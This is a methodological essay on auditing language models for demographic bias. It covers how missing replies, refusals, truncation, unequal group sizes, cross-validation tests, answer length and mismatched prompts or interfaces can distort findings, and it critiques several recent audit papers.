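Another approach is imputation, or filling in the missing values. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked GPT-4 for numbers such as an opening offer on a house or a starting salary for a lawyer. They combined 42 prompts with 40 names associated with Black or White men or women, and ran each combination 100 times, for 168,000 responses. They used names partly because GPT-4 often refused to answer when told a person's race. The prompts also asked for a "best guess". Only 0.04% of the responses lacked a number.

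Salinas and colleagues replaced each missing number with the median for the same prompt, race and gender. They cite Coppock on the danger of dropping failures, but they calculated the median from the answers that weren't missing, so their method, much like dropping, assumes that the missing answers would have resembled the rest of the group's. They say there is no evidence that missing responses are related to outcomes within a group, but such evidence would be hard to find when the outcomes are missing. Filling in many values this way would also make the data look less variable than they are.

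They publish the failures by group, so readers can check how much the choice matters. Of the 62 failures, 43 involved Black-associated names. Most of the failures came from a prompt about buying a house that gave no details of the house. On that prompt, GPT-4 failed to give a number 31 times in 2,000 for Black-associated names and 12 times in 2,000 for White-associated names.

The suggested offers on that prompt averaged $3,152 more for sellers with Black-associated names, a difference well within chance. If each of the 31 missing offers had been $200,000 below the imputed value, the difference would have almost disappeared. The gap between men and women on the same prompt was $44,163, and the imputed values would have had to be wrong by about $2 million each to account for it. The bicycle prompts had no failures. When the prompt gave no details of the bicycle, the average offer was $74 for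 Black-associated names and $154 for White-associated ones.

### Excluding failures and reporting them

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded failures but reported them for each version of a prompt. Eleven models read transcripts of invented emergency calls, in English or Mandarin Chinese, and chose one of five priority levels. Each call had two versions, such as one that described the suspect as a Black man and one that didn't mention race. When a reply wasn't just a label, a second model extracted the label or marked the reply as refused or unclear. Failures made up 0.1% of responses in the tests of religious appearance and gender, and 0.4% in the tests of race.

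Those rates are low, but each comparison in the audit uses only 30 responses per version. The race tests had 6,600 responses, so 0.4% is about 26 failures, almost a full set of 30. The failures may well be concentrated in a few sets, because the models ran at temperature zero and a model that refuses a call once will probably refuse it again. A single missing response leaves the average for its set uncertain by up to 0.13 priority levels, which is more than the average race effect of 0.082. Reporting failures by version lets readers see where missing responses could affect the results.

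In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) had seven models choose among five invented doctors whose ratings, fees and names varied at random. They set their rules for failures in advance. The software retried an unreadable reply up to twice with a stricter reminder, and they planned to exclude a model from any test condition in which more than 5% of its replies still failed. In the main condition, no model failed more than 0.8% of the time. But Mistral 7B failed 32.0% of the time when the researchers repeated each request five times, and 14.1% when they asked for a top three.

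Gillani and Baig counted a reply as a failure if it named none of the listed doctors. They tested whether failures depended on the details of the listed doctors and found no sign that they did. This test is less able to detect failures that depend on which doctor the model was about to choose. For example, if a model misspelled South Asian surnames more often than others, the audit would lose some of the replies that recommended South Asian doctors.

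Mistral exceeded the 5% limit on the repeated requests, but the paper still reports a result for them. Mistral gave its most common choice 73% of the time, the lowest figure of the seven models. Missing replies could have raised that figure if the calculation used only the readable ones, because the lowest possible share for the most common choice is 20% with five replies to a request but 33% with three.

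Retrying can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose a model refuses 5% of first attempts for group A and 30% for group B. If attempts are independent, two retries reduce the refusal rates to about 0.01% and 2.7%. An auditor who reported only the final rates would miss most of a 25-point gap that users would notice, so audits should also report first-attempt rates.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one thing in each of 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool, eight times each. It planned 80,640 requests and ran 78,708. A mechanical junk filter rejected 360 of the replies (0.5%), leaving 78,348 valid answers. The other 1,932 requests never ran, mostly because the models were no longer available, and they outnumbered the rejected replies by more than five to one. An audit that reports only its rate of valid replies can leave out requests that never ran.

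The filter rejected leftover formatting marks, replies of more than 15 words, bare acknowledgements and single letters. It took the last word of each remaining reply, so "A common color is blue" became "blue". This rule could also turn the refusal "I can't help with that" into the answer "that". Parikh therefore rescored the models without any multi-word replies or answers that repeated the category. The models' ranking by how unusual their answers were hardly changed (rank correlation of 0.999). Auditors comparing social groups could run the same check and report the number of rejected replies for each group.

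### How a token limit cuts off longer answers

The same token limit cuts off more answers in the group that gets longer ones. Suppose the limit in the invented audit is equivalent to 250 words, and that without it answers would average 200 words for group A and 150 for group B, with a standard deviation of 50 in each group. If lengths follow a normal distribution, the limit cuts off about 16% of group A's answers and 2% of group B's.

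If the auditor keeps the cut-off answers, the gap in average length shrinks from 50 words to about 46. If the auditor drops them, it shrinks to about 38, because the longest answers are removed entirely. Keeping them is therefore better for measuring length, but a judge may mark an unfinished answer down. The best solution is to collect the answers again with a higher limit.

*Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), a study of whether each model has its own writing style, shows that a token limit can cut off one model's texts far more often than others'. Rudnicka and Juzek had six recent models write up to 1,000 texts on each of four topics, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. They counted a text as cut off if it had no closing punctuation and its word count was at least 80% of the limit. By this rule, 4% to 16% of GPT-5.4 Mini's texts were cut off, depending on the topic, compared with fewer than 0.5% for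 every other model. GPT-5.4 Mini also wrote the most. On health misinformation, where its texts were cut off most often, it produced about 1.26 million words, 30% more than the next wordiest model.

The rule may miss some cut-off texts. Taken literally, it requires 1,638 words, but 2,048 tokens hold only about 1,460 English words at 1.4 tokens per word. It did catch some texts, so either those texts averaged fewer tokens per word or the software converts the limit to words. An auditor can avoid the problem by saving the stop reason that many model services return with each answer.

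Rudnicka and Juzek also excluded texts in which a model got stuck repeating itself. These made up 1.6% of all texts but 12% to 14% of an older Mistral model's texts on health misinformation. The exclusion makes sense for a study of ordinary writing style, but because they made it before measuring vocabulary, their measure of repetition left out the most repetitive texts. As with deduplication, an auditor comparing groups would have to determine whether users receive such texts and, if so, count them.

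Reasoning models can reach the limit before they start the visible answer. Gillani and Baig excluded deepseek-r1:7b after a pilot in which all its replies failed this way. They treat this as a finding about how hard reasoning models are to audit, but the failures also depend on the limit they chose. If a group cue made a model reason for longer, that group could lose more answers even if its visible answers were as long as those for other groups.

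### When refusals differ by group

In some audits, refusals are too common to ignore. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) showed six models pictures of people from five ethnic groups and asked questions about them. Four models refused at most 2.2% of requests about any group. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of requests about Asian people and 35.4% about Black people, while Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% about Asian people and 49.1% about Middle Eastern people. With half the answers missing, the worst-case bounds on any yes-or-no measure would be about 50 percentage points apart, so the remaining answers are weak evidence of how these two models describe people.

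The study used only ten generated pictures per group, so features of particular pictures could explain some of the difference. The gap also appeared with ten real photographs per group, which makes this explanation less likely. The refusal rates include empty replies, which averaged 8.3% for Qwen2-VL and 7.4% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Some of these empty replies may have been technical errors.

The definition of a refusal can determine which group appears worse off. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to respond in one sentence to unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. Some prompts began with a self-description such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", and others signalled identity through dialect. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times, but only 38 of these failures were explicit refusals, and the rest were evasions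 such as asking for the full prompt.

The self-described White user got the most explicit refusals, 15 of the 38, but the self-described Black user got the most evasions, 630. Counting both, Gemma's failure rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for the Black user than for the White user. Those two prompts differed by a single word, so this is good evidence that the stated race mattered. It is weaker evidence for the paper's explanation that stating an identity sets off safety filters, because asking for the rest of an unfinished sentence can also result from confusion about the task.

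Haq and Saldías excluded failed responses from their other measures and acknowledge that this introduces survivorship bias. They found that answers to the self-described Black user were 0.005 less negative in tone, on a scale from 0 to 1, than answers to the White user, and suggest that the models were overcautious. But Gemma had failed to answer the Black user on about 29% of the prompts, and it failed more often on politics and religion than on gender. The missing answers could easily account for a difference that small. Their statistical model adjusts for topic and prompt, which helps only if the failures didn't depend on what Gemma would have written. Analysing Qwen's answers alone would be a better check, since none were missing.

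Whether a failure counts as missing data depends on whether users would have experienced it too. A server error that came from the auditor's own connection is missing data, because users would have received an answer. A refusal is usually an observed result, because users would have received it too. If group B's 50 failures in the earlier example were refusals, exactly 18% of its requests led to a flagged answer and 10% led to no answer. The 28% is then an upper bound on how often the model would have produced flagged answers if it had never refused.

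Auditors should therefore treat refusals as a separate outcome whenever the group cue could affect them. They can compare refusal rates between groups and test whether a gap exceeds chance by shuffling the failures among groups, as Young and Matthews did. Combining refusals and flagged answers into one score would hide that group B gets fewer flagged answers but also less help.

When a harmful request targets a group, a refusal protects that group, so a lower refusal rate leaves it worse off. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested harmful requests aimed at different groups. Among religious groups, refusal rates were highest for Jews and Muslims and lowest for Taoists.

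Declining to choose can also be reasonable. Gillani and Baig counted such replies separately from unreadable ones, arguing that when the doctors differ only in name, declining is easier to defend than choosing by name. The models declined in 0.39% of their responses.

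## Group sizes in tests that guess the group from the answer

Refusals and errors can leave an auditor with more answers for one group than for the other. This mostly makes comparisons of averages less precise, but it can create a false difference in a classifier audit, which tests whether a trained classifier can guess from an answer which group asked. If the classifier beats chance on answers it wasn't trained on, the two groups' answers must differ in some way.

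This kind of audit can find differences that nobody thought to count, because the auditor doesn't have to decide beforehand which words or qualities to compare. But it can't show whether a difference matters. A model that greeted one group with "Hi" and the other with "Hello" would do as badly as one that gave the two groups different advice.

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) sets out the procedure for two groups with equal numbers of answers. The auditor labels each answer with its group, shuffles the answers, trains a classifier on some of them, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the groups' answers don't differ, this accuracy should be close to the chance level of 50%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives its standard deviation as √(1/(4n)) for n test answers, or 2.2 percentage points for 500 answers.

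### What unequal groups do to accuracy

The chance level is 50% only if the groups are equal in size. Suppose failures leave 700 answers from group A and 300 from group B. A classifier that always guesses A would be right 70% of the time, and an auditor who expected 50% would report a large difference that doesn't exist.

The auditor could instead compare the accuracy with 70%, called the majority baseline. This prevents the false alarm, but it can hide a real difference. Suppose the model opens with a greeting in 60% of its answers to group A and 40% of its answers to group B. With equal groups, a classifier that guesses A whenever it sees a greeting, and B otherwise, is right 60% of the time. With 700 answers to group A and 300 to group B, even an answer without a greeting is more likely to come from group A (280 answers against 180). The most accurate strategy is then to always guess A,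 which scores 70%, the same as the majority baseline.

Balanced accuracy avoids both errors by calculating the share of correct guesses within each group and averaging the shares. Another option is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random answer from group A a higher "A" score than a random answer from group B, with ties counting as half. Neither depends on the group sizes:

| Classifier | Accuracy, 500 and 500 | Accuracy, 700 and 300 | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
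|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses A | 50% | 70% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Guesses A if there is a greeting | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |

Balanced accuracy works only if the auditor also balances the training. A classifier trained for plain accuracy on the 700 and 300 answers would learn to always guess A, so its balanced accuracy would be 50% despite the difference in greetings. Giving group B's answers more weight during training fixes this. The simplest remedy is to collect equal numbers of answers from both groups, or drop 400 of group A's answers at random.

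*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with unequal group sizes. Claude guessed the race of social media users from their posts and was right 79% of the time, but 79% of the users were White. It correctly identified 96% of the White users, 17% of the Black users, 22% of the Hispanic users and at most 3% of the users in each remaining category. Pagan and colleagues see little evidence that Claude did more than exploit the base rates.

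The same figures suggest that Claude did detect some information about users' groups. Averaged over the six categories, they give a balanced accuracy of about 23%, against a chance level of 17%. Claude labelled 17% of Black users as Black, but it can't have given that label to more than 4% of White users. The evidence is thin because the panel had only 86 Black and 52 Hispanic users. Still, a score equal to the majority baseline doesn't show that the text contains no information about the group.

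### An audit of AI librarians

Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, used classifiers to test three small open models from 2024 that answered emails from invented patrons in the role of a librarian. First names signalled the patron's sex, and surnames signalled one of six racial or ethnic categories. In the academic setting, patrons asked about a special collection, the origin of a sports team's name, or a city's population. In the public setting, they asked how to sign and return a form, upload a résumé, or recover an email password. The researchers drew the question independently of the name, so a classifier couldn't guess the group by recognising the question.

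Each run had 500 emails, with a quota of 41 or 42 for each of the twelve combinations of sex and race. Five runs gave 2,500 responses per model and setting. No request failed, so every quota was met. Always guessing the sex with more emails would have been right at most 50.4% of the time.

The researchers gave the classifiers only the 50 most frequent content words for each model and setting. They weighted each of these words in each response by TF-IDF, which rises with the word's count in that response and falls with the number of responses that contain it. They trained three kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a small neural network, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Each was trained on four runs and tested on the fifth, rotating so that every run was the test set once.

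This procedure, called cross-validation, gave five accuracies per classifier. A t-test then compared their average with chance. Three models and three classifiers made nine tests for each setting and characteristic, so the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by nine to get 0.0056. These are the margins over chance in percentage points, with an asterisk for those that passed:

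| Setting and model | Average words | Sex: logistic | Sex: neural | Sex: XGBoost | Race: logistic | Race: neural | Race: XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic, Llama-3.1 | 222 | 3.64* | 1.92 | 5.76* | 0.53 | −0.51 | 0.89 |
| Academic, Ministral | 215 | 1.32 | −0.40 | 0.88 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.47 |
| Academic, Gemma-2 | 165 | −1.12 | −0.12 | 0.92 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.61 |
| Public, Llama-3.1 | 369 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.49 | −1.43 |
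| Public, Ministral | 358 | −1.64 | −0.76 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.37 | 3.09 |
| Public, Gemma-2 | 296 | −0.28 | −0.92 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Only Llama's academic responses differed significantly by sex. To find out why, the researchers ran a regression on individual words, and only "dear" stood out. Llama opened with "Dear" and the patron's name in 66.1% of its responses to women and 48.4% of those to men.

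That gap is larger than a reader might infer from the margins of 3.64 and 5.76 points. When two equal groups differ on a yes-or-no feature, guessing from that feature alone is right 50% of the time plus half the gap. Guessing "woman" whenever a response began with "Dear" would have been right 58.9% of the time, a margin of 8.9 points. All three classifiers did worse than this one-word rule, probably because the other 49 words mostly added noise. A small margin therefore doesn't mean the underlying difference is small, and the near-zero margins elsewhere in the table are weaker evidence of no difference than they seem.

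Wang, Clark and Peña describe the method as a first screen. Responses that use the same words equally often can still differ in accuracy or in how well they answer the question.

### The earlier study of six models

*Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) had already tested the same three models on academic questions, along with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama was the only model with a significant result for sex. Its margin with logistic regression was 5.00 points, again because of the word "dear", which appeared in 66.2% of responses to women and 48.4% of responses to men.

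The 2026 paper most likely reanalysed the 2025 study's responses, because the average lengths of the three open models' academic responses, and their confidence intervals, are identical in both. If so, it doesn't independently confirm this finding, but comparing the two papers shows how much the result depends on the analysis. The 2025 study gave the classifiers 120 words for most models and 60 for Gemma and Claude, whose answers were shorter. With 50 words in the 2026 paper, XGBoost's margin for sex in Llama's responses rose from 2.32 points to 5.76 and became significant. Logistic regression's margin for race fell from 1.93 points, which the 2025 study marked as significant, to 0.53.

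The 2025 paper also exaggerates the importance of the greeting, stating that the patron is roughly 2,700 times more likely to be a woman when "dear" is present. That number describes a full unit of TF-IDF weight, far more than a single "dear" contributes. The percentages show that "dear" roughly doubles the odds.

The 2025 study did check whether its method could find differences. Each email stated the patron's role, such as faculty or undergraduate, and the study also used the classifiers to predict this role from the response. Seventeen of the 18 tests were significant. The margins were largest for Claude, where XGBoost predicted the role correctly 54.4% of the time, against a chance level of 16.7%. But a stated role is a much stronger cue than a name, so these results don't show that the classifiers could detect a subtle response to names.

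Gemini's results show that even a small imbalance can matter. After the researchers removed duplicates and failed responses, Gemini had 1,976 responses instead of 2,500, and one sex had 1.06 times as many as the other. Always guessing the sex with more responses would be right 51.5% of the time, a margin of 1.5 points. The largest margin for sex in Gemini's responses was 1.85 points. The researchers considered any ratio below 1.5 well balanced, but at that ratio the same strategy would give a margin of 10 points, more than either paper found for sex in any model.

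### Why two tests disagree about Ministral

The largest race margin in the 2026 audit, 3.09 points for Ministral in the public setting, was not significant. A simple calculation suggests that it should have been. If a classifier guesses among six equal groups at random, its accuracy over 2,500 independent responses has a standard error of

√(1/6 × 5/6 / 2,500) = 0.75 percentage points

The margin is about four times that. A binomial test, which treats the 2,500 guesses as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.00003, far below the threshold of 0.0056.

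The tests disagree mainly because the t-test estimates the noise from only five accuracies. Because that estimate is rough, the average margin must be at least 5.4 standard errors to pass, compared with 2.8 for the binomial test, which treats the standard error as known. If the five runs varied as much as chance predicts, a race margin would have to reach about 4 points to pass the t-test. Ministral's 3.09 points could easily reflect a real difference that the test was too weak to confirm.

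With only five runs, significance also depends heavily on how much the accuracies vary between runs. By the same calculation, a margin for sex would normally need to reach 5.4 points, but Llama's margin of 3.64 points passed. Its five accuracies must have had a standard deviation below 1.5 points, although chance alone would typically produce 2.2. In the 2025 study, Llama's race margin of 1.93 points was marked significant, while a larger margin of 2.33 points for Claude was not. A binomial test would find Claude's margin significant and Llama's not. Llama's margin may not have passed the t-test either, because its published interval implies a p-value of about 0.006 and the study's threshold was 0.0028.

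The binomial test is too lenient, because the guesses aren't independent. Each run serves as the test for one classifier and as training data for the other four. Suppose that, by chance, Ministral used the word "scanner" more often for Hispanic patrons in both the first and second runs. Training on either run would help a classifier guess the other, so the same coincidence would raise two of the five accuracies. Noirhomme, Lesenfants and Gomez (2014), in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, confirmed on random data that cross-validated accuracies don't follow the binomial distribution.

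The t-test also assumes that the accuracies are independent. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, explain that reusing the same data for training and testing makes the accuracies correlated, so the usual estimate of their variance is too small. Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, simulated brain scans that contained no signal, and the t-test still detected a signal more than 5% of the time. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, calculated 95% confidence intervals in the usual way from cross-validation on 2,047 datasets and found that they covered the true value only 55% of the time. Those datasets were tables rather than texts, and the intervals, unlike a t-test, did not allow for the small number of accuracies.

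The Nadeau–Bengio correction widens the standard error to allow for shared training data. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026), a study of medical images, used it to compare several models. With five runs of 500, it replaces 1/5 in the variance with 1/5 + 500/2,000, which makes the standard error 1.5 times as large. After this correction, the 2025 result for sex in Llama's responses would only just pass, with a p-value of about 0.0026 against that study's threshold of 0.0028. If the binomial standard error for Ministral's race result were also 1.5 times too small, the margin would be 2.8 standard errors, almost exactly at the threshold. This rough estimate suggests that Ministral's result is borderline and deserves a better test.

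### Permutation tests and fresh answers

A permutation test measures what chance produces instead of assuming it. The auditor shuffles the group labels within each run, which breaks any link between answers and groups but keeps the quotas. The auditor then repeats the whole cross-validation, including the training, and records the accuracy. After many shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (number of shuffles + 1)

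The p-value can't fall below the audit's threshold of 0.0056 with fewer than 180 shuffles. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* used a version of the shuffle test that takes less compute, keeping the classifiers' guesses fixed and shuffling only the labels of the test data. This version can't capture coincidences shared between training and test runs, because the classifiers never train on the shuffled labels.

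The auditor also has to shuffle the right units. In Schreiber and Krekelberg's simulations, measurements taken close together were similar and usually had the same label. Shuffling individual labels still gave too many false positives, while shuffling whole blocks of measurements gave the correct rate of 5%. An audit that collects 50 answers for each of 20 names has the same problem, since answers to the same name may resemble each other. The auditor should shuffle the labels of the names, so that all 50 answers to a name share a label. In the library audit, the researchers sampled a name for each email, so shuffling individual labels within a run should be adequate.

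Another solution is to train the classifier on all the existing answers and test it once on new ones. The binomial test is then appropriate if each new answer's group is assigned at random, because no answer is used for both training and testing. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* applied binomial thresholds to separate test data. For 200 trials and two equal classes, accuracy had to exceed 56% to be significant at the 0.05 level. New brain recordings are expensive, but an auditor can cheaply collect another 2,500 answers from a small open model.

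### Names left in the answers

Before training the classifiers, Wang, Clark and Peña removed "Mr.", "Ms.", "Mrs." and "Miss" so that the classifiers couldn't use them, but they left the patrons' names in the responses. A response that begins "Dear Sarah" reveals the patron's sex even if the model treats everyone alike, because the model copies the name from the email.

This probably did little harm, because the classifiers saw only the 50 most frequent words, and the researchers drew names from such large national lists that any single name is unlikely to have been among them. A classifier that read every word, or an embedding of the whole response, could use the names to guess the group. Auditors can replace every name with the same marker, which hides the name but still shows whether the model used one. A single marker would also be better than deletion for honorifics, since deleting them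 would hide the difference if a model wrote "Mr." to men but used first names for women.

In some audits, the classifier is bound to succeed because the text is supposed to indicate who is speaking. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios in the voice of people from different groups, and a classifier identified the group with over 90% accuracy. That accuracy isn't by itself evidence of stereotyping.

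### Longer answers give a classifier more to read

Margins for two models aren't directly comparable if one writes longer answers. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why with programs that detect AI-written text by averaging a score over its tokens. The random variation in that average shrinks as the text gets longer, and the number of tokens needed to reach a chosen detection rate is

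n = (1/ρ) × ((z₀σ₀ + z₁σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))²

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the average scores per token for human and AI text, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of those scores. The factor ρ, at most 1, allows for dependence between neighbouring tokens, and z₀ and z₁ depend on the acceptable rates of false alarms and missed detections. If the difference between the averages is half as large, the detector needs four times as many tokens.

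The same reasoning applies to a classifier that guesses between two groups. When its accuracy is close to 50%, its margin over 50% grows roughly with the square root of the answer's length. In the 2025 study, Claude's responses averaged 163 words and Gemini's 427. Suppose both models' responses differed between men and women by the same amount per word. If the classifier's margin was 3 points for Claude, it would be about 4.9 points for Gemini, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that Gemini was more biased.

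In tests of real detectors, text length strongly affects accuracy. With thresholds set to flag about 5% of human texts by mistake, the best of Janga and Zhan's three detectors caught 10.5% of AI texts at 10 tokens and 59.1% at 200. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) cut essays of about 300 words down to as few as 50, and every detector became less accurate. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), classifiers that predict which model wrote a text also became more accurate when they were given more of each answer.

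The square-root rule applies only to differences spread throughout an answer, not to a greeting, which appears once however long the answer is. In the library audit, Llama's public responses were much longer than its academic ones, but the margins for sex were smaller. Claude wrote the shortest responses in the 2025 study and had the largest margins for patron role. Length therefore can't explain most of the variation between models in these two papers. An auditor who wants to compare models can give the classifier the same number of words from each answer, though this omits the ends of the longer ones.

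### A classifier that sees only length

When the groups' answers differ in length, length alone can reveal the group. In the invented audit, answers average 200 words for group A and 150 for group B. Suppose lengths in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 words. A classifier that saw only the word count, and guessed A for anything above 175 words, would be right 69% of the time. If a classifier that reads the full text scores 70%, it may be detecting almost nothing except the difference in length.

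An auditor should therefore train a length-only classifier on the same data splits and report its accuracy beside the full classifier's. Data in *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (Leinonen and Denny, 2026) show how informative this baseline can be. In that study, a language model rated how likely each answer was to have been written by GPT-4o rather than a student. On a short question about code, it tended to rate the students' answers as more likely to be artificial, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.42, worse than guessing. GPT-4o's answers were on average 2.3 times as long as the students'. If lengths were roughly normally distributed, ranking the answers by length alone would give an AUC of about 0.95.

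Neither library paper reports response lengths by sex or race, but the published intervals allow a rough check. Llama's academic responses had a standard deviation of about 100 words. Length alone could produce XGBoost's margin of 5.76 points only if responses to one sex averaged about 30 words longer than responses to the other. A greeting adds only two or three words, so length is an unlikely explanation unless the responses also differed in some other way. Counting the words in each group's responses would show whether length explains the margin.

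The auditor can't find what the content contributes by subtracting the length-only accuracy from the full accuracy, because longer answers contain more advice and examples, so length and content partly carry the same information. To test for a difference at equal length, the auditor has to change the data or the score. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trims each pair of human and AI texts to the length of the shorter one. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) keeps the full texts and uses regression to remove the effect of length from the classifier's scores. The adjustment changed the AUC for single answers by at most 0.01 in every comparison but one, where it fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

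*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) offers a third method, which weights the answers. Applied to length, it would give group B's 200-word answers extra weight if they were rarer than group A's, so that the weighted groups had the same mix of lengths. If answers of equal length don't differ between the groups, the weighted accuracy should then be 50%. The auditor needs separate answers for estimating the weights, training the classifier and testing it, and the groups' lengths have to overlap.

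All three methods estimate a direct effect. If the model itself writes less for one group, the length-only classifier's success is evidence of unequal treatment, even if the full classifier finds nothing more once the lengths are equal.

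## Different prompts, models or interfaces behind the groups

Equal group sizes bring a classifier's chance level back to 50%, but a balanced corpus also needs each group's answers to come from the same mix of prompts, models and settings. If the mix differs, the groups' answers can differ even if every model treats the groups alike.

### Pooling answers from several models

Suppose an auditor collects 500 answers per group from two models. One model averages 400 words per answer and the other 100, whichever group is asking. If the wordy model supplies 80% of group A's answers and 20% of group B's, the averages are

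- group A: 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 100 = 340 words
- group B: 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 100 = 160 words

The false gap of 180 words is the difference between the two shares (60 percentage points) times the difference between the models (300 words). It can also hide a real gap in the opposite direction, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. If both models wrote 10% more for group B, the averages would be 340 words for group A and 176 for group B, so group A would still seem to get longer responses.

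Few auditors would overlook a split of 80% to 20%, but smaller imbalances arise easily. Suppose both models receive 250 requests per group, and the wordy model fails on 50 of group B's. If the auditor drops the failures, the wordy model's share of group B's answers falls from 50% to 44%, and the average length of group B's answers falls from 250 words to 233.

Response length can vary widely between models. In *Not the Same Protector*, the median reply to the same typed message was 404 words from Gemini and 118 from GPT.

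### Prompts that were supposed to match

Groups can also get different prompts without the auditor noticing. The dataset discrim-eval, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023, contains 9,450 prompts that call for yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to award a scholarship. A language model wrote the prompts, which combine 70 scenarios with three genders, five races and nine ages. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* sorted them into 1,890 sets of five prompts that should have differed only by race, but in 1,729 sets (91.5%) other words differed too.

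In a scenario about military recruitment, for example, the prompts describe 30-year-old Black, Asian and Hispanic men as "young" but White and Native American men of the same age as "not young". In another, about a film award, the prompt for a 30-year-old White man has no typos, while the one for a Native American woman of the same age has five.

The 91.5% figure overstates how flawed the average prompt is, because one typing error in any of a set's five prompts is enough for the set to be counted. If errors occurred independently, about four in ten prompts would need to differ from a common text to produce that figure. Scattered errors mostly add noise, but errors that vary with the group across the whole dataset are more serious. For example, the unfinished article "a(n)" appears in 27% of prompts about men, 33% about women and 47% about non-binary people.

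The researchers didn't rerun the original study, so the effect on its results is unknown. They discarded five scenarios, including two in which "yes" was bad for the person, and rewrote the other 65 as templates in which only the words for race and gender change. They also dropped age, which had produced implausible profiles such as a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher. With the templates, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 still favoured Black people, and Qwen favoured women. Vohra and Ravikiran report that the original study found favouritism towards women and minorities, so the direction of that finding seems to hold, though the models tested with the templates are newer.

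Vohra and Ravikiran's own audit, which found no significant bias in its main tests, put Black and White names on different job applications when it tested whether rewording the rating instruction mattered. With one new wording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and those with White names 3.43, which seemed to reverse the small advantage that Black names had under the original wording. But the applications that now carried Black names had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, and those that now carried White names 3.39, so the new wording had left the gap almost unchanged.

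The mismatch came from the schedule that assigned names to applications. There were 12 applications and 40 names. If a program goes through both lists in order, restarting each when it reaches the end, the first application is only ever paired with names 1, 5, 9 and so on, because 12 and 40 are both multiples of four. If every fourth name belonged to the same race, that application would never appear with a name from another race.

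When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the wordings on shared applications, the apparent racial contrast shrank from −0.32 standard deviations to −0.01. They then reassigned the names, with the same quota of each group for every application, and found a contrast of +0.01. The problem would have been visible in a table of race by application, but not in the total number of names used for each race.

### The same question through an API or an app

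Most auditors send requests through an API, the connection that lets one program use another, while most users type or speak to an app. The route can change the length of the answer. *Not the Same Protector* sent a message of about 120 words, from someone injured in a fight, 30 times by each of three routes. These are the median lengths of the replies in words:

| | API (spoken message) | Voice app | Text app |
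|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 276 | 76 | 217 |
| Gemini | 45 | 44 | 404 |
| GPT | 84 | 113 | 118 |
| Grok | 106 | 42 | 388 |

Claude wrote six times as much as Gemini through the API, but Gemini wrote nearly twice as much as Claude in the text app. Part of this reversal comes from using different models, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite through the API and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the apps. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model used on all three routes, but through the API it received a transcript with measurements of the voice instead of a recording. The two app columns are easier to compare because each company's voice and text replies came from the same named model.

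The replies differed in content as well as length. Every typed message got advice to seek medical care, but only 10 of Grok's 30 voice replies gave that advice, compared with between 21 and 25 for each of the other models. An auditor who compared people speaking in one accent with people typing in standard English could mistake this difference for a bias against the accent.

*Challenges of Auditing* kept the model version the same across interfaces and asked it 50 patient questions three times. GPT-5.3's answers averaged 268 words through the API and 377 in ChatGPT. ChatGPT Health, a version for medical questions, averaged 373 words on the 42 questions that activated it. ChatGPT's answers were 41% longer than the API's but mentioned only 14% more new clinical concepts, such as diagnoses or tests, so the difference in length overstated the difference in content.

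GPT-5.4's answers averaged 425 words through the API and 451 in ChatGPT, but the ChatGPT figure includes a short preamble displayed before each answer. Without the preamble, the ChatGPT average was 380. ChatGPT's copy button leaves the preamble out, so an auditor who used the button and one who saved all the displayed text would disagree about which route gives users more text.

Some API responses contain almost no text to analyse. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, gave GPT-5.3 multiple-choice questions about bias and safety. On the safety questions, 39.1% of API responses consisted only of an answer choice, compared with 1.5% in ChatGPT. Turning on web search cut the API figure to 4.9%, so audits need to match settings as well as interfaces across groups. Without search, accuracy differed by less than three percentage points between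 the API and ChatGPT, so an auditor who checked only accuracy could have concluded that the two were interchangeable.

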